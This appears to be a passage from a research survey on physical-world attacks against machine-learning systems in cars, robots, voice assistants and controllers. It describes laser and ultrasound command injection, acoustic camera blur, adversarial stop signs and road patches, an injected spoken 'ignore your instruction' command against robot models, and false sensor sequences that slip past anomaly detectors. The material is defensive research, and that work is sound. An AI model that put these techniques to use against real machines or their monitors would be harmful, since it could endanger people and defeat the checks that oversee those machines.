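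The researchers tested inaudible voice commands on 16 device models, including phones, an Amazon Echo speaker and an Audi car, and on seven speech recognition systems. They counted a command only if the system transcribed every word correctly. Nearly all the devices accepted the commands, but the maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. Much of this variation came from the hardware. Apple's Siri accepted a command from 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s, but from only 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s.

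The attacker needed a nearby loudspeaker and knowledge of the device model, but did not have to touch the device or change its settings. Some assistants are designed to respond only to their owner's voice, but when Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 others still woke it.

Later researchers extended the range to about 7.6 metres with an array of 61 loudspeakers. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, extended it much further by using laser light instead of sound. They varied the brightness of the beam in step with a recorded voice and aimed it at the microphone's opening, and the microphone produced the same electrical signal as if someone had spoken.

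Light seems to produce a signal in the microphone in two ways. Light striking the microphone's chip creates a small current, which the circuit amplifies as though it came from sound. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque resin, that signal disappeared, but light on the microphone's thin membrane still produced a signal. They suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate.

The researchers tested seventeen devices with four commands, and required each device to recognise all four correctly in three consecutive attempts. Every device was vulnerable at close range, although one assistant never recognised the word "laser" and so was tested with only three commands. Two smart speakers accepted commands from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. A voice-controlled thermostat accepted them from 70 metres, while the maximum range for phones and tablets was between 5 and 20 metres.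 The attack also worked between buildings and through closed windows.

Such an attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone and a similar device to study beforehand. Through the window, the attacker can also see the speaker's indicator lights, which show whether it has accepted the command.

The speech model correctly transcribes what the microphone delivers, so the injected command is not an adversarial example. As with the false road image that Khazraei and colleagues describe, a more robust model would not help. Sugawara and colleagues report that attackers could use light to unlock a front door, open a garage door and start a car linked to the owner's account. These attacks worked because many assistants accept any voice, and some that ask for a PIN allow unlimited guesses.

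Defenders can use physics too. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a detector that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels. EarArray would not necessarily detect light.

### Cameras, and what later work has added

Many cameras contain a motion sensor that measures shake and a stabiliser that moves the lens or adjusts the image to compensate. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how this feature can be used to attack the vision systems of autonomous vehicles. Sound at the right pitch makes the motion sensor register movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for movement that did not happen, which blurs the image and can cause an object detector to make errors.

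The attacker can partly control the direction and strength of the blur, but not individual pixels. Even so, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024) reports blur that hides objects, creates false ones or changes their labels, in tests with five object detectors and two lane detectors. Kevin Fu, one of the Poltergeist researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *There are ghosts in your machine* that engineers can ignore a one-in-a-billion event when dealing with ordinary risk, but an adversary can make it happen every time.

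Lasers can also exploit the way most modern cameras read an image row by row. A rapidly switched beam leaves stripes instead of a uniform glare. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) reproduces the effect on seven cameras and finds, partly in simulation, that it significantly degrades object detection. The stripes change common measures of image distortion much less than blinding the camera with a laser does, so a monitor that relied on those measures could miss the attack.

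Researchers have also combined routes. *TPatch* (2024) presents a printed patch that takes effect only when sound blurs the camera's image in a particular way. The attacker can leave the patch in view and choose when to activate it, but has to solve the problems of both the patch and the sound.

*Banshee* (2026) went beyond blurring the image and used sound to steer the camera. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it level. By studying the gimbal beforehand and adjusting the sound during the attack, the researchers could push the camera's aim in a consistent direction and make the tracking software lose its target or follow another one. They demonstrated this on a commercial drone. Being able to adjust during an attack is an advantage of sending a signal over using a printed patch, which cannot change once it is in place. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026)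 only simulates the blur that sound would cause, so its results are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do outdoors.

The same approach also works on sensors that guide physical actions more directly. Sugawara and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which light misled the sensor that counts drops of medicine in an infusion pump. *GhostTac* (2026) examines the touch sensors that robots use to judge their grip. Electromagnetic interference could raise or lower the reported force without contact, and every sensor tested was vulnerable. A robot that received a falsely low reading might squeeze harder.

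*SenTrojan* (2026) identifies two limits on these attacks. The attacks depend on a weakness the sensor already has, so a method that works on one type of sensor may fail on another. The attacker also has to keep transmitting, because the effect is hard to sustain once the signal stops. *SenTrojan* avoids the first limit by planting a weakness in the sensor's circuits, but this requires access to the hardware, which the laser and ultrasound attacks did not. *PhantomTac* (2026) avoids the need for a transmitter by misleading magnetic touch sensors with small permanent magnets. These need no battery, so the attacker can place them and leave.

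### Eight sensor attacks on robot models

Most of this research tested one sensor at a time. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on sensors that feed a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and returns robot movements. They chose eight published attacks. Six targeted the camera, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound, and two targeted the microphone.

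The researchers first reproduced the effects of each attack in software, using their own recordings for some and published descriptions for others. They then ran four models, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast, on four sets of simulated tasks, which tested spatial arrangements, different objects, different goals and longer sequences of actions. Finally, they attacked a real robotic arm that had two cameras and a microphone. Its task was to pick up a block and place it elsewhere.

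In simulation, the damage varied widely. OpenVLA succeeded at between 54% and 88% of tasks without an attack, but the strongest laser glare reduced its success rate to zero on all four task sets. OpenVLA-OFT fell to 6% on the object tasks but still completed 88% of the spatial ones. Projected light hardly affected pi0.

The effect of the microphone attacks depended on how much the robot needed the instruction. When noise blocked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the object tasks, where the scene showed what to do, but only 10% of the goal tasks, where the same scene could call for different actions. The other microphone attack added a sentence telling the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. This cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to between 0% and 7%, while pi0-fast performed almost as well as before. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each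 model follows language, so making a robot follow its owner's instructions more closely may also make it more vulnerable to this attack.

The figures below are for pi0, which did well both in simulation and on the real arm when it wasn't under attack. The simulated column gives the average over the four task sets, using the strongest setting for any attack that had several.

| Attack on pi0 | Simulated tasks completed | Real runs completed, out of ten |
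|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 |
| Laser glare | 53% | 0 |
| Projected light | 91% | 1 |
| Interference, colour stripes | 93% | 6 |
| Interference, image cut and misjoined | 76% | 0 |
| Laser, colour stripes | 76% | 3 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 |
| Noise over the instruction | 18% | 0 |
| False instruction added | 78% | 9 |

Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and real results as closely aligned, but for pi0 they match only in which attacks can work, not in how much harm the attacks do. Every camera attack did more damage on the real arm than in simulation, and projected light went from almost harmless to almost always effective. Across all four models, 19 of the 24 combinations of model and camera attack left the robot with no successful runs.

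That comparison has limits. The real task was different from the simulated ones, and the researchers had adapted the models to it with only an hour of recorded movements, so the models may have been less robust to begin with. The researchers also ran each combination only ten times, and OpenVLA completed only five of its ten runs without an attack. Under the threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the robot's model, but the researchers chose their attack parameters from simulations with the same four models.

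Real attacks made the arm drop objects, hit its surroundings, grasp the wrong item or move erratically. Any of these physical failures would be enough for an attacker who wants only to sabotage a production line, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could choose which one occurs. The false instruction comes closest to showing such control because it specifies a result, but the published success rates count failed tasks and do not establish that the robot stood still each time.

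### Sending valid data that misleads

An attacker on a network has to send messages that follow a protocol, the agreed format and order in which devices exchange messages, because a receiver discards malformed messages before any model analyses them. Xu and Li point out that an attack on a traffic classifier must also keep the packets in a workable order and ensure that the malicious traffic still does what it was meant to do.

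The gradient method changes a classifier's inputs independently, and can therefore produce values that no real traffic could have. Suppose a model looks at the number of packets and their average size. An attacker who has to send ten packets of 1,000 bytes can lower the average to 550 by adding ten packets of 100 bytes, but this doubles the number of packets. The attacker cannot change the average alone without rewriting the original packets. The protocol may allow the ten extra packets, even though they are a large change as measured by ε, but changing a single bit in the wrong field may make a message invalid.

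Radio adds another constraint, because the attacker can reach the model only through a shared channel. *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* reports a simulation in which a device listens briefly to the channel, and a neural network uses the device's ten latest measurements to decide whether the channel is free. If the network decides it is free, the device transmits and waits for an acknowledgement. The attacker cannot query the network or see its inputs, but can hear whether acknowledgements follow. It uses 1,000 such observations to train its own neural network to predict when a transmission would succeed.

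The attacker then transmits during the brief listening period, choosing moments when this will affect the device. The device wrongly judged a free channel to be busy in 92% of cases, up from 3%, and its throughput fell from 96.43% to 8.04% of the best possible. A second version imitated a user with higher priority, to whom the device must give way for several time slots. This reduced throughput from 79.62% to 11.92% and needed 46% fewer transmissions, since each one silenced the device for longer.

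This attack requires a transmitter within range but no password. It keeps a device from reporting, which could matter a great deal if the device is a smoke detector, but the simulation doesn't include a machine that acts on the missing data. The simulation also assumes that the attacker transmits at the same power as the device.

An attacker who can open the hardware can alter inputs more precisely than the other routes allow. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots controlled by language models, describes a small circuit inserted between a camera and the robot's processor. The circuit can alter each frame before it reaches the processor, and software checks there will not detect the change. This is close to the laboratory attack on pixels, but the attacker first needs physical access to the robot.

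### Easier ways in, and the record of incidents

A person with a stolen password or an unpatched controller can often command the actuators directly, without fooling any model. This may work from another country and on thousands of identical devices at once, whereas a laser needs a clear line of sight to each microphone. If real attackers take the easiest route, most of the attacks above may never be used outside the laboratory.

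The cases that Kulothungan and colleagues collect support this objection. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software that spread on USB drives to Iranian nuclear facilities. It damaged centrifuges through their controllers while the monitoring systems showed normal operation. In 2017, the Triton malware compromised safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, so the attackers could disable emergency shutdowns. Both were real attacks by capable groups, and neither depended on deceiving a learned model.

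Kulothungan and colleagues also discuss demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not that criminals or governments have carried it out.

| Case | Status | Way in | Did a learned model misread its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Real attack with physical damage | Malware on USB drives | No |
| Triton, 2017 | Real attack on safety equipment | Malware in the controllers | No |
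| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Demonstration | Remote access to engine, brakes and steering | No |
| Insulin pumps, 2019 | Demonstration, followed by a US recall | Remote change to the dose | No |
| Zhang and colleagues; Sugawara and colleagues | Research tests on consumer products | Ultrasound or light at the microphone | No, it transcribed the false command correctly |
| Lu and colleagues | Laboratory test on a robotic arm | Signals at cameras and microphone | Yes, in the camera attacks |

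The objection describes these incidents well but is weaker as a forecast. Attackers fool models when the model is the barrier, as the altered phishing pages and the wigs used against face recognition showed. A factory controller that follows fixed rules has no such model to fool. As more machines act on camera or microphone input, the model becomes a more useful target, particularly where the owner has fixed the passwords and installed the updates, neither of which stops a microphone from responding to light.

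The routes also overlap. Stuxnet used a conventional break-in to gain software access and then supplied false readings. The laser attack on a smart speaker uses an unusual physical signal, but the garage door opens because the speaker doesn't check who is talking, a fault much like a missing password.

The lack of reported incidents is also less informative than it seems, because sensor attacks may leave little trace. In the robot system that *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* analyses, no main component keeps signed, tamper-proof logs of its commands, plans or sensor data. After an accident, investigators could not tell whether the cause was an operator's instruction, a bad plan, a false sensor reading or network interference. They could mistake an attack for a malfunction, but they also could not cite an unexplained malfunction as evidence of an attack.

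## Whether a fooled model makes the machine act wrongly

An attacker who gets a false signal past a sensor may fool one component without making the machine act wrongly. Some researchers think the rest of the system will often filter out the error. Others, who think these attacks differ in kind from attacks on conventional machine learning, expect most errors to reach planning and control. Stop signs make a good test because the wrong action, failing to stop at the line, is easy to define.

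### Stop signs on a simulated road

Wang and colleagues tested three attacks on four object detectors. The attacks, designed by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022), use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a detector. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a fast family, and the fourth was Faster R-CNN, which is slower but often more accurate.

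The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each of nine distance ranges, they used at least 400 frames to calculate how often a detector found the sign.

These rates then determined how often a simulated car detected the sign. The simulator can report the sign's position in every frame. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the real frames at some distance, the program randomly deleted 60% of the simulated detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, then to a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving software, and finally to a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The car's braking determined its distance from the sign in the next frame, and therefore the deletion rate for that frame.

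Averaged over all distances, the attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph for each of five pairings of attack and detector. It did not cross the stop line in any of the 150 runs.

Each pairing completed thirty runs without a violation, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10%. The pairing with the 5.2% miss rate is also a poor test of filtering, because that attack barely worked on the detector. Wang and colleagues suspect that its designers built it for a differently trained copy of Faster R-CNN. The other four pairings had miss rates of 41% or more, so why those attacks caused no violations needs an explanation.

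### Why a few detections are enough

At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop, so it had to detect the sign before it got that close. Under the Zhao attack, one version of YOLO still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres away, the last stretch where the car could stop in time.

A car at 30 mph covers 5 metres in about 0.37 seconds. If the camera takes 30 frames per second, that is 11 frames. Treating the frames as independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of them depends steeply on the miss rate:

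| Chance of missing the sign in one frame | Chance of missing it in all 11 |
|---|---|
| 0.096 | about 6 in a trillion |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The planner reacts to a sign only after the tracker accepts it, which typically takes three or four detections in a row. At a detection rate of 90.4%, the chance of detecting the sign in every frame of a given group of four consecutive frames is 67%, and 11 frames contain eight overlapping groups. The tracker is therefore very likely to accept the sign before the car reaches its braking point.

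After that, the attacker has to make the tracker drop the sign. With the most persistent setting Wang and colleagues considered, this takes 40 consecutive misses, or 1.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, during which the car travels about 18 metres. If the tracker last detected the sign 33 metres away, it would still have the sign in memory when the car had to brake.

These calculations and the simulation, which deleted detections at random, assume that misses in neighbouring frames are independent, but real misses tend to cluster.

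Clustered misses would make weak attacks more dangerous. In the extreme case, an average miss rate of 9.6% could mean that the detector misses the sign in all 11 frames of about one approach in ten and sees it in every frame of the rest. Without clustering, the attack would almost never hide the sign for all 11 frames.

Clustering could also make strong attacks less reliable. If a detector finds the sign in only 10% of frames, and detections are independent, the chance of four in a row within 11 frames is less than one in a thousand. If the detector instead found the sign throughout one approach in ten and missed it throughout the rest, the tracker would accept it in 10% of approaches. That share could be higher if the clusters were shorter but still long enough for the tracker to accept the sign. The study may therefore have made weak attacks look too harmless and strong ones too reliable.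 Replaying the recorded detections in their original order, at the right speed, would preserve the clusters.

### What the earlier attacks got wrong

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, both related to the distances for which the attackers had optimised their patterns.

One is that the attackers prepared for the wrong mix of sizes. They optimised each pattern over images of the sign at many sizes, which they drew evenly from a range. But a sign of width L at distance D has the width s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. For a car moving at constant speed v, with a camera taking η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of image width is:

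frames at size s = ηfL / (v s²)

Doubling the sign's size in the image therefore cuts the number of frames showing it at that size to a quarter. For example, a sign might be 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, 60 at 20 metres and 240 at 5 metres. As the car drives from 40 metres to 5, the sign is 30 to 60 pixels wide for 57% of the approach. Sampling sizes evenly would devote only 14% of the attacker's optimisation to that range.

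The other explanation is that the attackers chose the limits of the range without considering the car. They included distances too short for the car to stop, which also made the pattern less effective at longer distances. In a simulated comparison using the Eykholt attack, a pattern optimised for sizes from 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in an average of 70.5% of frames. Extending the range to 416 pixels reduced the average to 51.9%. The broader pattern worked almost perfectly at 4 to 5 metres but hardly ever between 5 and 20 metres.

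Their redesigned attack, SysAdv, corrects both faults by drawing sizes in proportion to 1/s² and covering only the system-critical range. The researchers applied it to three of the original pairings. The table omits speeds for which they reported no comparison.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical range | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
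| Eykholt, YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| Jia, YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| Jia, YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| Jia, YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| Jia, YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% result needed an extra adjustment to smooth the pattern. On average, the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. Correcting only the mix of sizes raised it by about 20 points, and correcting only the range raised it by about 28.

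An attack's overall miss rate, a component-level score, is a poor guide to whether it will make the car run the sign. The original Eykholt attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames but caused no violations. The redesigned Jia attack on YOLO v5 hid it in only 62.3% of frames, yet the car ran the sign in most trials at 30 mph and in all trials at 35 mph.

### Where the filter was weaker

The original result depends on hard braking. At 35 mph, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 20 metres to stop, but one that slows by 3.4 needs about 36. With the gentler braking, the original Jia attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and in 50% with another. Harder braking brought both figures back to zero.

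The attack was probably not the only cause of these violations. Between 35 and 40 metres, YOLO v5 detected even an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames, so a gently braking car would have had trouble stopping anyway. But the comparison shows that the same detector and altered sign can be safe or dangerous depending on how hard the car brakes.

Pedestrians were harder for the system to protect. Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The original pattern caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds. With YOLO v2, the car hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 mph. The redesign raised the average to 82%.

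The T-shirt results show that tracking does not always make published attacks harmless. They are consistent with the argument that an attack has to sustain its effect over the right distances, which the T-shirt did better than the stop-sign patterns. Both sets of results come from simulations in which the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on a real driving system.

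### Sign readers in commercial cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four such cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the US. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The researchers tried to hide the signs with the same three attacks as before. Because the manufacturers keep their models secret, the researchers generated the patterns on two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

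Only 2 of the 30 tests succeeded, both involving stop signs and the same car. In each, the attack hid the sign in all three attempts. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' designers tested them on unfamiliar models.

One possible reason is what Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorisation, in which a car keeps a sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there.

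This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. Divide the approach into m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let x be the chance that an attack works in any one period. If the periods are independent, the chances over the whole approach are:

hiding a real sign = xᵐ

planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With a component-level success rate of x = 0.5 and five periods, an attacker would hide a real sign from the car 3% of the time but plant a false one 97% of the time. The chance of fooling the car therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on x.

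The researchers extended this calculation to miss rates measured at different distances. For attackers with full knowledge of the detector, the estimated success of the Eykholt attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of the Jia attack from 47.5% to 5.2%. The estimated success of the Zhao attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while that of the Zhao method for planting false signs reached 87.6%. Like the stop-sign simulation, these estimates treat separate periods as independent. If misses cluster, hiding a sign would be easier than estimated.

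Memory cannot explain every failed attack on the road, because attacks also failed on the one car without it. The only car that was fooled did have memory. Some patterns may not have worked on the cars' models, regardless of what happened to the detections afterwards.

The low speed of the tests may also have helped the cars resist the attacks. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. Covering that distance takes around 22 seconds at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of continuing to work through each second, it would last 22 seconds about 10% of the time and 4 seconds about 66% of the time. An attack that failed in the car park might therefore do better at normal road speeds.

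A car can also still stop when its dashboard fails to show a stop sign, if the driver sees the sign and brakes. The tests followed the error through the complete sign reader, which is further than most studies go, but they are stronger evidence about commercial sign readers than about whether commercial cars would break traffic laws.

### A road patch that did steer the car

Other attacks have targeted the whole system from the start. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) attacked automated lane centring, which steers a car along the middle of its lane. They designed a patch that looks like dirt on the road but misleads the model that finds the lane lines.

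Sato and colleagues defined success by where the car went. Because steering changes the camera's next view, they had to optimise the patch for the views the car would have after it began to drift. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real driving, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time against a production lane-centring system. It took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than a typical driver needs to react. Further tests in a simulator, and with attack traces fed into a real vehicle, produced a 100% collision rate.

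The results differ from those of the stop-sign attacks partly because the tasks differ. Missing a stop sign matters only if the tracker also loses it, and a few correct frames can prevent that. A lane-centring system continually adjusts the steering, so even a brief error can move the car, and a car near the edge of its lane has little room to recover. The lane-centring attackers also designed for the whole system from the start, as Wang and colleagues did with SysAdv. When researchers design an attack only for the model, its failure against the whole system may be due as much to the attack's design as to the machine's defences.

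### Do end-to-end models lose the filter?

An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a planned path or a set of movements. It may have no separate tracker, so if filtering depends on one, end-to-end models should be easier to push into wrong actions. Three studies from 2026 tested such models in closed-loop simulation, but each measured success differently.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated route of 1,130 metres. They distorted only the camera images, by imitating acoustic blur or electromagnetic interference or by adding digital changes that create ghost objects, while the other sensors worked normally. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle or 0.7 for running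 a red light. A car that finishes the route after one of each scores 42.

Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only one frame in eleven, or about two per second, still reduced it to 36, the score that two collisions with other vehicles would produce. A tracker that drops an object only after five consecutive misses would have kept tracking it through isolated bad frames. The drop to 36 is the most direct evidence in the three studies that an end-to-end model can lack this kind of filter.

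Interfuser lost much less under the same sparse blur, going from 74 to 70. Sahu and colleagues credit a safety controller that restricts its actions. This would support the filtering view, since the protection comes from outside the learned model. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the scores are erratic. Interfuser scored 100 under three of its 18 attack settings, compared with 74 without an attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The test used one route and penalized single events heavily, so a few chance collisions can change the ranking.

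A low score can also represent very different events. Under the strongest interference, applied to every frame, Transfuser scored 0.26 because it left its lane and got stuck after about 3 metres, without a recorded violation. Under constant blur, it scored almost the same but drove 65% of the route and committed many violations, which is much more dangerous to other people.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognise the three attacks from camera images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, after training on the same types of attack. They did not connect it to the driving models, so this too is a component-level result and does not show that the car could stop safely once the monitor recognised an attack.

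Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, studied robot arms controlled by world-action models, which learn to predict both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. Their attacker could alter the camera data directly, within a limit of roughly 8/255, and test altered versions on the model before each new set of movements. An attack succeeded if the robot failed its task. The attack reduced one model's completion rate from 96.5% to 43.1% on one set of simulated tasks, but only from 92.1% to 84.4% on another.

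Random noise of the same size caused much of the damage. For the two models with published noise results, it accounted for almost three quarters of the drop in completed tasks:

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future and actions jointly | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% |
| Predicts the future, then the actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% |

As Li and colleagues emphasise, the designed attack does more harm than noise, but the comparison also shows that these robots were fragile even to noise. That fragility is a safety problem, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could steer the robot towards a particular result. The attack was also slow. The prototype took more than two seconds to find its changes, even with a single test per set of movements.

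Some designers hope to check a robot's planned actions against the future it predicts. Li and colleagues therefore tried to disrupt the actions while leaving the prediction intact. This attack was nearly as damaging as the version that didn't try to preserve the prediction. The actions and the prediction can diverge, but the attack still changed the predicted images by an average of 13.04 on the researchers' scale, only about 7% less than the other version's 14.01.

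*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) examines NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which take in camera images and text and produce a written explanation and a path for the car. The attack left the images alone and corrupted the text with random capital letters, scrambled words and spelling errors. In the closed-loop tests, the researchers used one random corruption per run and did not search for an especially harmful one.

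Attacks succeeded against the older model, Alpamayo1, in 72% of 50 simulated driving clips, and against its successor in 48%. An attack counted as successful if the car strayed further from the reference path than it had without the attack, by more than a set threshold over a sustained period. The 36 successful attacks on Alpamayo1 added only about three or four collisions. A car can move noticeably off its path without hitting anything, so the 72% figure falls somewhere between component-level and system-level success.

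The written explanations were an even poorer guide to how the car drove. In separate tests without feedback, Teymoorianfard and colleagues could try up to 100 corruptions per scene. They changed the meaning of Alpamayo1's explanation in about 84% of cases, but the collision rate in those cases fell slightly, from 8.6% to 7.7%. Large changes in the explanation often came with little change in the path, and the reverse also happened. So even when a model has no separate tracker or planner, the car may not act on a wrong output.

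These results suggest that end-to-end models can lose the protection of an explicit tracker, but not that every error leads to a harmful action. None of the three studies compares the same machine with and without a tracker. All three use simulators, and their results may not carry over directly to real machines. When Lu and colleagues attacked a real robot arm, camera attacks did more harm than in simulation.

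### When the output is an alert

Some connected cameras raise an alarm only when they detect a person. An intruder who fools such a camera succeeds at the system level if nobody receives a useful alert. That depends on the rule that turns detections into alerts, rather than on brakes and steering, as it would in a car.

Suppose an intruder is in view for ten seconds, the camera analyses five frames per second, and a printed pattern hides him in 95% of frames. If one detection triggers an alert, he escapes notice only if the pattern works in all 50 frames, which has about an 8% chance if misses are independent. If the system waits for five detections in a row, he almost always escapes.

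The stricter rule prevents false alarms, but it also filters out correct detections. An attacker who instead wants to cause false alarms needs only one false detection under the first rule but more than one under the second. Designers therefore have to know which error the attacker wants to cause, because a tracker's success at keeping a car from missing stop signs doesn't show that a similar filter would protect a building.

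### A test that would separate the views

The most informative experiment would run the same attack on the same machine with its tracker on and off. Researchers would record the sequence of model errors, the tracker's list of objects, the commands to the actuators and the physical result. If the tracker filters out the model's errors, switching it off should sharply increase violations without changing the detector's miss rate. Researchers could then test an end-to-end model, trained for the same car and sensors, on the same scenes. If end-to-end designs are more dangerous, this model should cause violations at miss rates where the tracker would have prevented them.

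The researchers would have to define success in advance as a physical event, such as crossing the stop line or hitting a pedestrian. They would also need repeated runs without an attack, to show how much the machine's behaviour varies by chance, and runs with random noise of the same size as the attack, to show whether any failures come from the attack's design or from a general sensitivity to noise. They should optimise the attack for the complete system, because if an attack built only for the detector failed, a better one might still succeed.

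Ten runs per setting are too few to show that violations are rare. If a car completed 300 independent runs without a violation, researchers could be 95% confident that the true violation rate was below about 1%. Most of those runs could be done in a simulator, at different speeds and braking strengths. Researchers could then check the simulated rates with fewer runs on a closed track, using a real camera and keeping the detections in their natural order.

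## When feedback enlarges a false reading

A tracker can keep a car from missing a stop sign by ignoring a few bad frames. Feedback can also help a machine recover from an error. If one false reading keeps the boiler on for too long, the room gets slightly warmer, the next readings rise, and the heating system waits longer before it heats again. But this correction relies on the sensors, so an attacker who falsifies a whole sequence of readings can make the feedback increase the error.

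Ma and colleagues expect errors to grow in such feedback loops generally, while control theorists expect them to grow only in unstable machines. A model with one variable is enough to show what the difference depends on.

### One false reading and a sequence of them

Let x be a machine's distance, in centimetres, from where it should be. At each time step t, the distance changes as follows:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

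Here u is the controller's command. Without a command, a small deviation grows if a is above 1 and fades if a is below 1. The controller receives a reading y and commands u = −k·y, where k sets how strongly it reacts. When the readings are correct, y equals x, and each step multiplies the deviation by a − k. With a = 1.1 and k = 0.6, the deviation halves at each step, whereas without the controller it would grow by 10%.

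Suppose one reading is 1 cm too high. The controller pushes the machine 0.6 cm in the opposite direction. If all later readings are correct, the deviation falls to 0.3 cm, then 0.15 cm, and is below a thousandth of a centimetre after ten more steps.

Now suppose that the attacker subtracts an amount s from every reading, so y = x − s, and increases s by the machine's own factor:

s(t+1) = a·s(t)

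The next reading is then:

y(t+1) = x(t+1) − s(t+1)
= a·x(t) − k·y(t) − a·s(t)
= (a − k)·y(t)

The readings shrink by the factor a − k, as they would without an attack. But the true deviation is x = y + s, so as the controller brings y to zero, the machine ends up a distance s from where it should be.

The attack stays hidden because the false offset changes as a real deviation would. A detector that predicts each reading from the previous reading and command finds a mismatch only at the start, when s appears. The table shows an attack with a starting offset of 1 cm on three machines, each with k chosen so that a − k = 0.5.

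| Machine's own factor, a | True deviation after 10 steps | True deviation after 50 steps | Reading after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6 cm | 117 cm | Almost 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 cm | 0.005 cm | Almost 0 |

Over 50 steps, the offset grows about 117-fold when a = 1.1 and shrinks to 0.5% of its original size when a = 0.9. When a = 1.1, an attacker who starts with 0.1 cm instead of 1 cm makes the initial mismatch ten times smaller, but needs about 24 more steps to do the same damage.

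### Bounded errors can still do harm

A self-balancing scooter behaves like the machine with a = 1.1, and a heated room is closer to a = 0.9. A car's position in its lane resembles a = 1.0, since nothing pulls an unsteered car back to the middle. A small error in the car's heading can also make its offset from the middle grow by a constant amount per second.

False readings can also cause harm in machines that settle by themselves. If a thermometer always reads 3 °C too low, a thermostat set to 20 °C heats the room to 23 °C. The feedback doesn't enlarge the error, but it does make the room too warm by the same amount. A freezer whose compressor stays off warms only to the temperature of the kitchen, but that is enough to spoil the food.

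A lasting offset is harder to hide in such a machine. When a is below 1, the attacker has to keep adding d at every step, so that s(t+1) = a·s(t) + d. The readings then contain an unexplained push of −d at each step. The offset never exceeds d/(1 − a), or 10d for a = 0.9. If d is a tenth of the standard deviation of the random disturbances, the detector cannot detect the push from a single step. Over 900 steps, however, the average push would stand out from the noise by about three standard errors.

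### The general result

Khazraei and colleagues extend this argument to machines with cameras, several sensors and neural networks. In their model, a camera turns the machine's true state x into an image G(x). A vision network estimates part of the state from that image, and its error stays below a known limit near normal operation. Other sensors measure part of the state directly, and the anomaly detector uses both sources.

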